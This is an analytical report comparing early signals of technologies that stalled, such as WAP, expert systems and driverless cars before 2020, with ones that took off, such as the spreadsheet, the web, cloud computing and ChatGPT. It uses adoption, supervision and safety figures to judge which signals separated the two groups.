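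People still help the cars remotely. When the software cannot decide how to proceed, office staff look through the car's cameras and answer a query or suggest a path. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for such help in California in the third quarter, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That is about 73 an hour across the state. If each takes five minutes of somebody's time, about six people would be busy on average, for a fleet of perhaps 2,000 cars. More must be on duty to cover busy hours and queries from moving cars, but clearly far fewer than one person per car. However, the rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters.

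Research on crashes is favourable to driverless cars. Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

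The most useful check comes from Teoh and colleagues, because they work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. Until June 2025 driverless firms had to report even slight bumps, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so a raw comparison for those years would make the cars look worse than they were. The three researchers read the reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. Judging each report is subjective, and the study doesn't cover freeway driving. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the cars often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure and so weakens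 the injury figures but not the crash count.

Tesla, which made the boldest promises, is well behind Waymo. In January 2026 it began giving some rides in Austin without an employee in the car, and in July The Philadelphia Inquirer still described it as testing driverless vehicles. The Chinese operators are closer. Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025, similar to Waymo's figure that spring. Pony AI plans to put 2,000 robotaxis in Europe with Uber, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

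### Which measures misled

Demonstrations misled people the most. In 2012 Google released a film of a blind man riding in the driver's seat to buy a taco, and in 2016 Tesla released one of a car driving itself through Californian suburbs. A Tesla engineer later testified that his team had mapped the route in advance and that a car had hit a fence while they were working on the film. Even an accurate film can mislead, because a short drive will almost never include the situations the car can't yet handle.

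Total test miles were not a much better measure of safety. Uber's cars had driven about 2 million miles by the end of 2017, a few months before one of them killed Herzberg. Most test miles had a safety driver, who prevented crashes that would have shown how safe the software was. Regulators still use mileage as an entry condition. California's 2026 rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). An average human driver would be very unlikely to kill anyone in that distance, so completing it reveals little about the risk of deaths.

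Newspapers paid most attention to disengagements, the times when a safety driver took over or the software handed back control. California made firms that tested with safety drivers report these every year. In 2019 Baidu ranked first with 18,050 miles per disengagement, ahead of Waymo's 13,219. But Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles, with six disengagements, while Waymo had driven more than a million. Each firm also chose its own roads and judged which takeovers it had to report. Only very large gaps meant much, and one in 2018 was a real warning. *The New York Times* reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions, at a time when Waymo was reporting about 5,600 in California.

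Removing the safety driver was more informative, because the firm then bore the full consequences of any mistake. Paid rides showed that strangers wanted the service on ordinary days. Expansion to new cities was more informative still, because it tested whether each city required years of new work. Waymo's driverless miles grew from 74,000 to 20.9 million in four years in Phoenix, and from 140,000 to 5 million in one year in Los Angeles.

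None of these was enough alone. Argo had removed its safety drivers, and Cruise had paying customers and was expanding to several cities when it collapsed. But Cruise's cars still needed a lot of supervision. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations staff per car and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Waymo's rate in California in 2026 is one stop in about 200 miles. Cruise said that its cars often called for help before they needed it, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but different definitions seem unlikely to explain a gap of 40 times or more.

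### A failed forecast or a late arrival?

One reading is that the forecasts simply failed. People were supposed to own self-driving cars, but nobody can buy one that drives itself everywhere. Waymo's cars drive 6 million miles a week, about one in every 10,000 miles Americans drive. Most of the firms that made the promises lost their money. Lyft's president predicted that private car ownership would collapse in big cities by 2025, and it did not.

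The other reading is that, in the first section's classification, the technology arrived late in the same form. A passenger in San Francisco can order and pay for a taxi with no driver, which is what Google and GM had described. Independent researchers find that these taxis crash less than human drivers do.

The second reading is better for taxis in a few American and Chinese cities, and the first is right about privately owned cars. But the taxis' arrival was not inevitable. Waymo depended on Alphabet, Google's parent company, to fund it through more than a decade with almost no revenue, and an observer in 2022 could reasonably have expected it to shut down as Argo did. It is also uncertain whether fares cover the costs. Waymo raised another 16 billion dollars in February 2026, so it is too early to say that the service would survive without investors.

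### The signals in 2017 and 2026

| Signal | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat use | Unreadable. Only volunteers and employees could ride. | Probably strong. California rides rose 50 percent in a year, though that does not show how many riders return. |
| Paid expansion | None. Nobody was paying for driverless rides. | Strong in volume, unproven on cost. |
| Reduced supervision | Weak. Nearly every car had a safety driver, until Waymo removed them from a few cars in November. | Strong. No driver, and one remote stop in about 200 miles, but that rate has stopped improving. |
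| Work outside the showcase | Weak. Tests ran on roads that the firms had chosen. | Mixed. Service in 15 cities, but none on freeways. |
| Outside building | Looked strong. Carmakers and chip firms were spending billions on developers. | Moderate. Uber offers Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta. |

In 2017 the only encouraging signal was other firms' spending, which had already misled observers of WAP and expert systems. No driverless service was on sale, so the two signals that depend on customers could not be assessed. The lack of a service was itself a reason to doubt any date less than three years away.

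## What did technologies that took off look like in their first years?

Technologies that took off also had slow connections, awkward screens, loss-making suppliers and respectable critics in their early years. The spreadsheet, the World Wide Web, rented computing power and ChatGPT all spread widely, but an observer could have reasonably argued early on that each would fail. ChatGPT is the least certain example because most of its users pay nothing.

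### The spreadsheet, 1979 to 1983

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, went on sale for the Apple II in October 1979 at about 100 dollars. It showed a grid of cells that held numbers or formulas, and when the user changed a number, it recalculated every formula that depended on it. A manager who changed the wage rate in a twelve-month budget on paper had to recalculate the wage bill, total and profit for each month, 36 figures in all. With VisiCalc, the manager only had to type the new rate. Large firms could already recalculate budgets this way by renting time on a shared mainframe, but VisiCalc users didn't need a programmer or permission. They did need an Apple II, which cost 2,000 dollars or more with enough memory and a disk drive.

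Dan Bricklin had the idea for VisiCalc as a student at Harvard Business School, and he later recalled that a finance professor doubted it could compete with the mainframe services. Bricklin first meant to write it for a DEC minicomputer. In *VisiCorp History*, the head of VisiCalc's publisher, Personal Software, recalls persuading him to choose the Apple II. The Apple II showed only 40 characters per line, all in capitals, and its keyboard had no up or down arrows.

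Peter Jennings, a partner in Personal Software, gives the first monthly sales in *VisiCalc 1979*.

| Month | Copies sold |
|---|---|
| October 1979 (from the 17th) | 1,293 |
| November | 1,077 |
| December | 1,888 |
| January 1980 | 1,903 |
| February | 785 |
| March | 687 |

Sales fell by almost two-thirds between January and March, and anyone who saw those figures that spring could have concluded that the enthusiasts had all bought their copies. But more than 200,000 copies sold in the first two years, and more than 700,000 by early 1984, according to *How a software winner went sour* (1984).

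What people did to get VisiCalc was a better sign of demand than its monthly sales. When Jennings visited Tandy, which made a rival computer, he saw Apples on managers' desks, bought just to run VisiCalc for budgeting. IBM's managers were already competent users when he negotiated a version for the IBM PC. The Computer History Museum's *Dan Fylstra* (2004), an oral history of Personal Software's founder, credits the program with selling tens of thousands of Apple IIs. Jennings and Fylstra both have reason to tell a flattering story, but it is hard to see why else managers at rival manufacturers would have bought Apples.

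VisiCalc itself did not last. Its publisher, Personal Software, owed the developers 35.7 percent of its revenue from most sales, an unusually high royalty, and the two sides ended up in court. Meanwhile, Lotus 1-2-3, released in 1983 for the IBM PC, took their customers. The spreadsheet was a real arrival, but investors who had backed VisiCalc gained little from it.

### The World Wide Web, 1993 to 1996

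The web was about two years old in 1993, when programmers at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a free browser that showed pictures alongside text. A company could now show its catalogue to customers in other countries without printing or mailing it, and they could read it without making a long-distance call.

Matthew Gray, a student at MIT, counted 130 websites in June 1993, 623 that December and about 10,000 at the end of 1994. WAP also had about 10,000 sites in 2000, so a forecaster could not have distinguished the two from a single count of sites. The web kept growing, to about 100,000 sites in January 1996. By then half of the sites had commercial addresses, up from 1.5 percent in mid-1993.

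Using the web was slow. A common modem of 1994 received 14.4 kilobits a second, so a 50-kilobyte page, enough for a few pictures, took 28 seconds to load. Triplett (1998) cites a *Dilbert* cartoon from May 1997 in which time spent waiting for web pages wiped out the information age's productivity gains. The web was also fairly expensive. The online service AOL charged $2.95 for each hour beyond the first five in a month, or about 5 cents a minute, roughly a third of what BT Cellnet's WAP customers later paid. After AOL switched to a flat monthly fee in December 1996, so many people stayed connected that others could not get through.

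Sceptics of the internet had good facts on their side in 1995. In *Newsweek* that February, the astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote that his local shopping mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. In December, Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, predicted that the internet would collapse under its own traffic during 1996, which did not happen. A 1995 survey by the Times Mirror Center found that 14 percent of American adults went online, that few of those users considered it essential, and that email was the only feature they used regularly.

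Hardly anyone knew how to make money from web pages. Amazon sold $15.7 million worth of books in 1996 and lost $5.8 million. Advertisers spent only about $267 million on the American internet that year. Universities, taxpayers, employers and investors paid for most of what people read online. But customers did pay for access, and AOL's membership grew from one million in August 1994 to five million in February 1996.

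### Rented computing, from 2006

Cloud computing means renting computers and storage over the internet and paying according to use. Amazon began renting storage in March 2006, at 15 cents a gigabyte per month, and servers that August, at 10 cents an hour. Before then, a firm that needed a hundred servers for one day had to buy them.

In 2007 an engineer at *The New York Times* used Amazon's service to turn 11 million old articles into files that readers could open on the web. He rented 100 servers for about 24 hours, which cost 240 dollars before storage. He found an error in the files and ran the whole job again. The service suited small firms, which could start a website without raising money for equipment and paid by credit card each month.

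Amazon's early cloud service had serious gaps. A rented server lost its data when the customer switched it off, and Amazon did not offer permanent disks until August 2008. Storage failures in February and July of that year took customers' websites down for hours. *BusinessWeek* put Amazon's "risky bet" on its cover in November 2006, and Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, dismissed talk of cloud computing as gibberish in 2008. McKinsey made the most careful objection in 2009, estimating that a large company would pay $366 a month for computing that cost $150 in its own data centre.

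That estimate was reasonable for a company whose servers were busy all day, but much less relevant to customers whose needs rose and fell. Those customers kept using the service. Amazon reported that its customers were storing 2.9 billion files at the end of 2006, 14 billion a year later and 40 billion at the end of 2008, and it charged monthly for all of them. Outsiders could not tell whether the business was making money until 2015, when Amazon first published separate results for it, which showed a healthy profit.

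### ChatGPT, from November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. Developers had been able to pay for access to OpenAI's earlier language models since 2020, but ChatGPT gave the public a chat window that answered ordinary questions, with nothing to install.

People used chatbots for first drafts, explanations, translations and short pieces of code, which would otherwise have taken a helpful colleague or an hour of searching. Searching for information and doing work tasks remain among the most common uses of chatbots in the United States, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

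ChatGPT's worst fault was confidently stating facts it had invented. The programmers' site Stack Overflow banned its answers within a week of its release. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court cases ChatGPT had made up. That August, as traffic to AI sites was dipping, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether generative AI would turn out to be a dud. In 2024 Jim Covello, head of stock research at Goldman Sachs, argued that generative AI could not solve problems complex enough to justify the trillion dollars that firms planned to spend on it.

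In February 2023, OpenAI began selling a ChatGPT subscription for 20 dollars a month. Three years later ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers, or one subscriber for every 18 users. Businesses also pay for OpenAI's models, but the company expected to lose about 5 billion dollars in 2024 on revenue of 3.7 billion, according to press reports at the time. Marcus and Covello were wrong if they meant that people would stop using ChatGPT, but usage alone doesn't show whether the revenue will justify the spending.

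### How fast did people take up generative AI?

The best comparison of early adoption comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Nearly 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, according to an interview with Deming in the Harvard Gazette (2024). The internet had reached 20 percent after two years. The personal computer had reached 20 percent after three years, the earliest point for which data exist.

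How quickly each technology appears to have spread depends on the starting date. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, count from the first mass-market product, which they take to be the IBM PC of 1981 for computers and ChatGPT for generative AI. They count the internet from 1995. Counting from the Apple II in 1977, the computer took seven years to reach 20 percent, and counting from Mosaic, the internet took four. An equally early start for AI would be the language model OpenAI opened to developers in 2020, in which case generative AI took four years to reach 40 percent, so it spread faster than the other two on either set of dates.

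AI spread quickly partly because it cost little to try. A new computer owner in 1981 had to spend well over a thousand dollars, while a new ChatGPT user already had a phone or a computer and an internet connection. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the speed to existing infrastructure and to the ease of typing or speaking a request. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* claims that AI spread about twice as fast as television and four times as fast as mobile phones, but this comparison needs the same caution because both of those required people to buy a device.

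Surveys also differ in what they count as use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* tracks several of these surveys.

| Source | Date | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Gazette | August 2024 | Americans aged 18 to 64 who had used generative AI | nearly 40 percent |
| *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* | Late 2024 | Employed people who had used it for work in the previous week | 27 percent |
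| Gallup, cited by Appel and colleagues | 2025 | Employees who use AI at work, including those who do so only a few times a year | 40 percent |
| Verasight | December 2025 to January 2026 | Adults who had used AI tools in the past month | 64 percent |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | May 2026 | People who use generative AI at work or in personal life | 62 percent |

Gallup's definition of work use is much looser, so the figures for 2024 and 2025 do not show a rise from 27 to 40 percent. Changes within a single survey series should also be read carefully. For example, Pew Research Center changed its question in 2026, and had previously asked it only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots.

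How often people use generative AI matters more than the headline share who use it. In late 2024, 10 percent of employed people used it for work every workday and another 17 percent on some days of the week. In the Stanford tracker's latest count, nearly 90 percent of users return every week, but only a quarter of them, about 15 percent of the people surveyed, use it daily. Surveys now differ on whether use at work is still growing. Gallup and Bick's team report continued growth towards 50 percent, while Hartley and colleagues report a fall.

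### Electric motors and the forty-year wait

People can take up a technology long before it makes them more productive. The best-known case is the factory motor, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories worked before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned steel shafts that ran the length of the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and if a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room. Factory owners first used electricity to replace the engine and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor, and finally gave each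 machine its own.

With a motor on every machine, a factory no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so its owner could build a lighter, single-storey one. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and could change one department without stopping the others. But few owners would scrap a sound building to get these benefits, and architects and engineers had to learn the new layouts.

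In 1889, American factories had about 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, roughly a quarter of one percent of their total power. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David as saying that the share was still under 5 percent in 1900. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts it at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. The same paper reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produce it, grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause.

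Scarcer, more expensive labour may also have raised productivity in the 1920s. Immigration from Europe had nearly stopped, and David and Wright point out that industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to use labour better. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, attribute only about 14 percent of the whole economy's productivity growth in that decade to electricity, even after allowing for benefits that spilled over into other manufacturing industries.

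The main challenge is to the claim that electricity took a long time to raise productivity. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) tests the idea that most factories gained little from early electricity simply because it was expensive. Power did not travel far at first, so the paper compares urban counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant with counties further away. In each group it measures how far energy-intensive industries pulled ahead of those that used little energy. Near the plants, the gap in output per worker began to widen soon after electricity reached factories, around 1900, and by 1920 it had grown about 10 percent more than elsewhere. Factories there also bought more equipment and reorganised their workforces within ten years. Comparing industries without regard to location shows the familiar long delay.

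Their result is persuasive about who gained early, and it weakens the idea that factories needed decades to learn how to reorganise, since those with cheap power did so quickly. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* likewise found that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified between 1905 and 1926 raised their productivity relative to those who did not. But these gains are in output per worker, which rises whenever a factory buys more machines, so they are not directly comparable with David's measure. David's account of the redesigned building still helps to explain the surge of the 1920s, but expensive power seems a better explanation for much of the wait before it.

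Differences in price trends also limit how well the history of electricity predicts the path of other technologies. Triplett objected to David's comparison of computers with electricity because computing power had become more than two thousand times cheaper in about 45 years, while electricity prices began to fall only in the fourth decade. Cheap computers quickly displaced mechanical calculators, whereas steam and water power survived alongside electricity for decades. David and Wright themselves warned against using electricity's history to predict the future of computers.

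### What the signals showed early on

Reduced supervision applies to none of the four cases, because a person directed the work in each.

| Signal | VisiCalc, 1979–81 | Web, 1993–96 | Cloud, 2006–09 | ChatGPT, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat use | Probably strong, but nobody counted it | Mixed. Few users thought it essential in 1995 | Strong. Stored files rose about fourteenfold in two years | Unclear at first, strong by late 2024 |
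| Paid expansion | Strong. Buyers paid in full, and some bought a computer too | Mixed. Customers paid for access but rarely for pages | Strong in sales, unknown in profit | Mixed. Millions subscribed, but OpenAI lost money |
| Reduced supervision | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Work outside the showcase | Strong. Rival computer makers used it for their own budgets | Strong. Strangers published on every subject | Strong, despite failures | Mixed. People used it for almost anything, and it invented facts |
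| Outside building | Moderate. Tandy and IBM wanted versions for their machines | Strong. Commercial sites multiplied | Strong. Start-ups ran their products on it | Strong, though investors paid for much of it |

The web had the weakest early record on repeat use and payment, and a forecaster who insisted on profitable sales would have dismissed it in 1995. VisiCalc's customers paid full price from the first month, although its monthly sales then fell for a while. Evidence on ChatGPT took the longest to arrive. OpenAI published weekly user totals, which could not show whether the same people were returning, and detailed national surveys of how often people used generative AI at work did not appear until 2024.

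## Which signals, visible at the time, separated the two groups?

Of the five signals, work outside the showcase separated the false starts from the real arrivals most clearly. Repeat use and paid expansion separated them partly, though the evidence has gaps. Outside building did not separate them. The comparison cannot test reduced supervision, because a person directed the work in all five real arrivals.

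Each mark in the table shows what an outsider could have concluded in the year beside it. The WAP row covers only Europe because WAP found customers elsewhere. For example, the telecoms consultancy Strand Consult counted more than 9 million Korean subscribers whose phones used WAP over a faster network.

| Technology | Repeat use | Paid expansion | Reduced supervision | Work outside the showcase | Outside building |
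|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAP in Europe (false start) | Absent, 2000 | Absent, 2000 | Not applicable | Absent, 2000 | Present, 2000 |
| Expert systems (false start) | Unknown, 1985 | Mixed, 1985 | Mixed, 1985 | Absent, 1985 | Present, 1985 |
| Driverless cars up to 2020 (false start) | Unknown, 2017 | Absent, 2017 | Absent, 2017 | Absent, 2017 | Present, 2017 |
| i-mode (real arrival) | Present, 2000 | Present, 1999 | Not applicable | Present, 2000 | Present, 2000 |
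| Spreadsheet (real arrival) | Unknown, 1980 | Present, 1980 | Not applicable | Present, 1981 | Mixed, 1981 |
| Web (real arrival) | Mixed, 1995 | Mixed, 1996 | Not applicable | Present, 1994 | Present, 1996 |
| Cloud computing (real arrival) | Present, 2007 | Mixed, 2008 | Not applicable | Present, 2007 | Present, 2008 |
| ChatGPT (real arrival) | Present, 2024 | Mixed, 2024 | Not applicable | Mixed, 2023 | Present, 2023 |

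Leaving out the last column, every real arrival has at least one "present" and no false start has any. Some marks are debatable, such as the "present" i-mode gets for repeat use because its subscribers kept paying a monthly fee, although nobody published how many were active. But the contrast with WAP was visible early. In April 2000, Network World reported that i-mode had 5.7 million subscribers, a tenth of Japan's mobile customers. Five months later, the German operator D2 admitted how little its customers used WAP.

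### Repeat use

People try a new product because of advertising or curiosity, but they usually come back only if it was worth the trouble. A product that keeps few of its users must constantly find new ones and eventually runs out of people who have not tried it.

A service's total user count can keep growing for a long time even if most new users soon leave. Suppose 100,000 people try a service each month, and 95 percent of them leave after that month while the rest stay. In the twelfth month the service has 155,000 users, and its owner can truthfully report 55 percent growth since launch. If no newcomers arrive in the thirteenth month, 60,000 users remain. A company that wants to look healthy will therefore publish totals, or count anyone who opened the product once as active. A better measure is the share of people starting in a given month who still use the product a year later.

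In the five of eight cases where repeat use was known, it was present in every real arrival and absent from every false start. For expert systems, it was unknown until Gill telephoned the owners in 1992, by which time most of the systems had fallen out of use.

Repeat use can also mislead when the loyal users are unusual. In *Harbingers of Failure*, Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2015) identified shoppers who systematically buy new products that flop. The more of a new product these shoppers buy, the less likely it is to succeed. The data covered more than 10 million transactions at 111 branches of an American convenience store chain, according to HKUST (2017), which describes the shoppers as having niche preferences. Computers are very different from groceries, but the same thing seems to have happened with Lisp machines. Lisp programmers loved them, but there were too few Lisp programmers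 to support an industry. An observer therefore needs to know who keeps using a product as well as how many people do.

### Paid expansion

Customers who buy more of a product are deciding from experience, and a price that covers the supplier's costs lets the product survive without investors. Telephone companies ran trials of video on demand in the early 1990s. It cost more to deliver than viewers would pay, according to ITU's *Internet for a Mobile Generation* (2002). Video on demand became popular only later, over the internet, once delivery was cheap.

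i-mode and VisiCalc support the signal, since customers of both paid willingly from the first year. The web, cloud computing and ChatGPT are weaker support because their suppliers either lost money or did not publish their profits. An observer who insisted on proof of profit would have rejected three of the five real arrivals. Paid expansion is therefore strong evidence when present, but its absence is weak evidence against a technology whose investors are still willing to pay.

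Expert systems are the most awkward case for this signal, because some owners, including DEC, reported large savings. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found that many systems had cut tasks from days to hours, minutes or seconds. Yet most of the abandoned systems in Gill's study had met their economic aims. One explanation is that a firm calculates savings while a system is new and its rules are up to date, before it pays for upkeep. Published cases also come mostly from satisfied owners. An observer in 1986 should have asked how many buyers had paid for a second system after maintaining the first for a few years.

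Suppliers can fake paid expansion by selling below cost, by investing in a customer who then spends the money on their product, or by adding the product to a bundle that customers already buy. The best test is whether customers stay after a discount ends, because those who do are paying the real price.

### Reduced supervision

An autonomous machine saves money only if it needs less human time than it replaces. Suppose a clerk who earns $40 an hour spends an hour on each case. A machine that costs $2 a case and needs 15 minutes of the clerk's help saves $28 a case. If the specialist who maintains it costs $140,000 a year, the firm breaks even at 5,000 cases a year. If the machine needs 45 minutes of help, it saves only $8 a case, and the firm needs 17,500 cases a year to break even.

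To save money, the firm needs more than U / (w(H − h) − c) cases a year, where U is the annual cost of upkeep, w the hourly wage, H the hours the job takes a person, h the hours of help the machine needs and c the machine's running cost per case. XCON paid off despite its large U because DEC sold so many computers. When h is close to H, a small increase in help can eliminate the saving.

Only expert systems and driverless cars can test this signal, how often people had to step in, and both were false starts. The best evidence therefore comes from comparing Waymo with Cruise. In 2026, Waymo's cars needed remote help about once every 200 miles, while Cruise's staff had intervened every few miles shortly before its service collapsed. Two companies are too few to prove a rule, but the arithmetic is a good reason to expect one.

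Experts could see the difficulty with expert systems at the time. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) wrote in *Expert Systems* that direct programming in Lisp, the style used for the early systems, suited jobs that needed a small, fairly stable body of knowledge. XCON's rules were changing constantly, so an observer who looked only at its accuracy would have missed the growing burden of maintaining them.

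Human time per case is probably the easiest signal to fake. A company can hide workers abroad, as Presto did, or leave customers to correct the mistakes. It can also lower the average by giving the machine only easy cases. An accurate measure includes everyone's time, including the maintainers', and is reported with a description of the cases the machine refused or never received.

### Work outside the showcase

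One signal of a real arrival was that the product worked in conditions its maker did not choose. Makers demonstrate a product where they know it works, and one that works only there will fail for many buyers. All three false starts lacked this signal, while four of the five real arrivals had it and the fifth, ChatGPT, was mixed. ChatGPT spread despite inventing facts, probably because in many uses, such as writing first drafts, people can easily notice and fix the errors, which a passenger in a driverless car cannot do.

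But the result depends on what the observer counts as the showcase. In Japan, i-mode worked on many sites that DoCoMo had not picked. Gregson reported that by August 2002 it looked likely to fall well short of its subscriber target in Europe. An observer who treated all of Japan as the showcase would have marked this signal absent, even though tens of millions of Japanese people relied on i-mode. The signal is most useful when the observer first states which market the forecast covers.

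A company can game the signal by expanding into places similar to the original, or by announcing many locations and providing little service in each. Tests are more convincing when someone with no stake in the result chooses the tasks after the product goes on sale.

### Outside building

Third parties lose their own money if they back the wrong technology, so their spending ought to be informative. Their spending can also help a technology succeed, as publishers' spending did for i-mode. Research on take-off gives this idea some support. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The market evolution and sales takeoff of product innovations*, studied products launched in the United States over 150 years and found that the entry of new firms explained the timing of take-off better than falling prices, which Golder and Tellis had emphasised. They argue that the first versions of a product are primitive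 and new firms improve it.

That finding cannot show whether entry separates false starts from real arrivals, because all 30 innovations in the sample led to successful markets (*What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, MIT Sloan Management Review). It also concerns competitors, while outside building means spending on products that depend on the technology. Some successful markets, such as dishwashers and vacuum cleaners, drew relatively few firms at first, while new firms made up much of the early competition in mobile phones and CD players (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007). Entry was common among the false starts too. Four companies were selling Lisp machines in the mid-1980s, and 61 had permits to test driverless cars in California in 2018.

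All three false starts had outside building, and only the spreadsheet is marked below "present" in that column. The signal is more useful if the observer asks where the builders' money comes from. Publishers on i-mode collected fees from readers, whereas most companies with WAP sites spent small sums in case WAP succeeded. Outside building that earns money from customers is a form of paid expansion. Builders who are only spending may be following the same forecasts as everybody else, and a supplier can hire them through partnerships and development funds.

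### Measures that both groups shared

**Press attention** did not separate the two groups. It was high for WAP and expert systems, and also for the web and ChatGPT. The tone of coverage was no better a guide, since newspapers and magazines also published prominent doubts about the web and cloud computing. The ITU argued in 2002 that press excitement usually collapses before a market begins to grow, so people call a technology a failure when its market has hardly started. It expected the mobile internet to take ten to fifteen years to succeed commercially, which proved roughly right. But the same argument can be made for a technology that never arrives, so it doesn't help tell the groups apart.

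**Investment** reflected confidence in both groups, so it did not separate them. European operators spent more than 100 billion dollars on third-generation licences, and GM spent more than 10 billion on Cruise, but Amazon and OpenAI also spent heavily. VisiCalc needed very little. Investors can also be right about an idea but lose money by backing the wrong form of it. The American telephone company AT&T merged with the computer maker NCR in 1991 because it expected telecommunications and computing to converge. It separated from NCR in 1995, as companies were beginning to commercialise the web, which did join the two industries.

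**Large alliances** made WAP look inevitable, since the WAP Forum's members included nearly all the important phone makers. Yet a single operator launched i-mode, and two small firms created and published VisiCalc. Agreement among companies can still matter for products that must work together, but it reflects what suppliers want to sell and doesn't show whether customers want to use it.

**Executives' stated intentions** were a weak signal because they committed no money. In early 1990 a Cutter Information Corp. newsletter noted that many companies had chosen to run their expert systems on mainframes but were putting off buying most of the software they needed. They first bought cheaper versions for personal computers so that their programmers could practise. The newsletter reasonably treated the mainframe sales as delayed, but companies could also easily cancel purchases they had not yet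 made. Suppliers' intentions were no better as a signal, since even ChatGPT began as a research preview.

**Polished demonstrations** preceded both real arrivals and false starts. When Steve Jobs presented the iPhone in January 2007, the prototypes crashed so easily that he followed a fixed order of steps his engineers had found to work. Six months later, the phone on sale did what he had shown. Tesla's 2016 film of a car driving itself was just as carefully prepared, but Tesla missed its deadline for a self-driven trip across the country.

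**Units shipped** can be very misleading when the technology comes inside another product, as WAP did in phones. Sales of standalone products can mislead too. By early 1990, VP-Expert, a program for building expert systems on a personal computer, had sold about 60,000 copies, half of them in the previous year. But schools had bought many of them, and according to Cutter's newsletter, schools and curious individuals probably accounted for most sales of such tools. Sales to people who are learning about a technology can grow quickly without anyone depending on it.

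### Three more technologies

The list of signals was not based on any of the following technologies, so they offer a modest test of it. One signal, reduced supervision, does not apply to any of them.

| Technology and date | Repeat use | Paid expansion | Work outside the showcase | Outside building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D television, 2013 | Absent | Mixed | Absent | Present, but withdrawing |
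| QR codes in the United States, 2011–13 | Absent | Not applicable | Mixed | Present |
| Text messaging, 1995 | Absent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Text messaging, 2000–01 | Present | Present | Present | Present |

Shipments of 3D televisions rose from 2.26 million in 2010 to 24.14 million in 2011 and 41.45 million in 2012, when they made up 19 percent of flat-panel sets, according to DisplaySearch figures in Advanced Television's *Global 3D TV sales up 72%* (2013). Advanced Television's *TV to drive demand for 3D-ready devices* reports that DisplaySearch, a research firm, had forecast about 180 million for 2019 while others in the industry were already saying that the bubble had burst.

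Repeat use was a much better guide, and would have led an observer to the right answer about 3D television in the same year that shipment figures still pointed the other way. About half of Britain's estimated 1.5 million owners of 3D sets watched the BBC's 3D coverage of the 2012 Olympics, but only 5 percent watched the Queen's Christmas message in 3D, according to The Register's *BBC abandons 3D TV, cites 'disappointing' results* (2013). A royal speech is a harsh test of 3D, but ordinary television also consists largely of people talking. Support from outside organizations had looked strong too, with 3D channels and broadcasts from ESPN and the BBC. Part of that support was not independent, because Sony, which made 3D sets, had partnerships with both broadcasters. Both broadcasters had announced their withdrawal from 3D by July 2013.

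QR codes, the square barcodes that phones can read, are a harder test. In June 2011, 14 million Americans, or 6.2 percent of mobile users, scanned one, according to Comscore's *14 Million Americans Scanned QR Codes on their Mobile Phones* (2011). ABA Journal's *Going Viral* cites a 2013 finding that only 21 percent of smartphone users had ever scanned one. It also cites a 2012 claim that 97 percent of consumers did not know what a QR code was, which seems to conflict with Comscore's count unless people did not recognise the name. Most phones needed a separate program to read the codes. Advertisers printed them anyway, so building by outsiders was again a misleading signal.

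An observer who called QR codes a failure in 2013 would have been right for several years. Then, in 2017, iPhone software began reading codes directly through the camera, as Apple's *QR Code Recognition on iOS 11* describes, and in 2020 the pandemic gave restaurants a reason to replace paper menus. An estimated 83.4 million Americans scanned a code in 2022. The early signals reflected a real obstacle to adoption, but they could not show whether someone would remove it.

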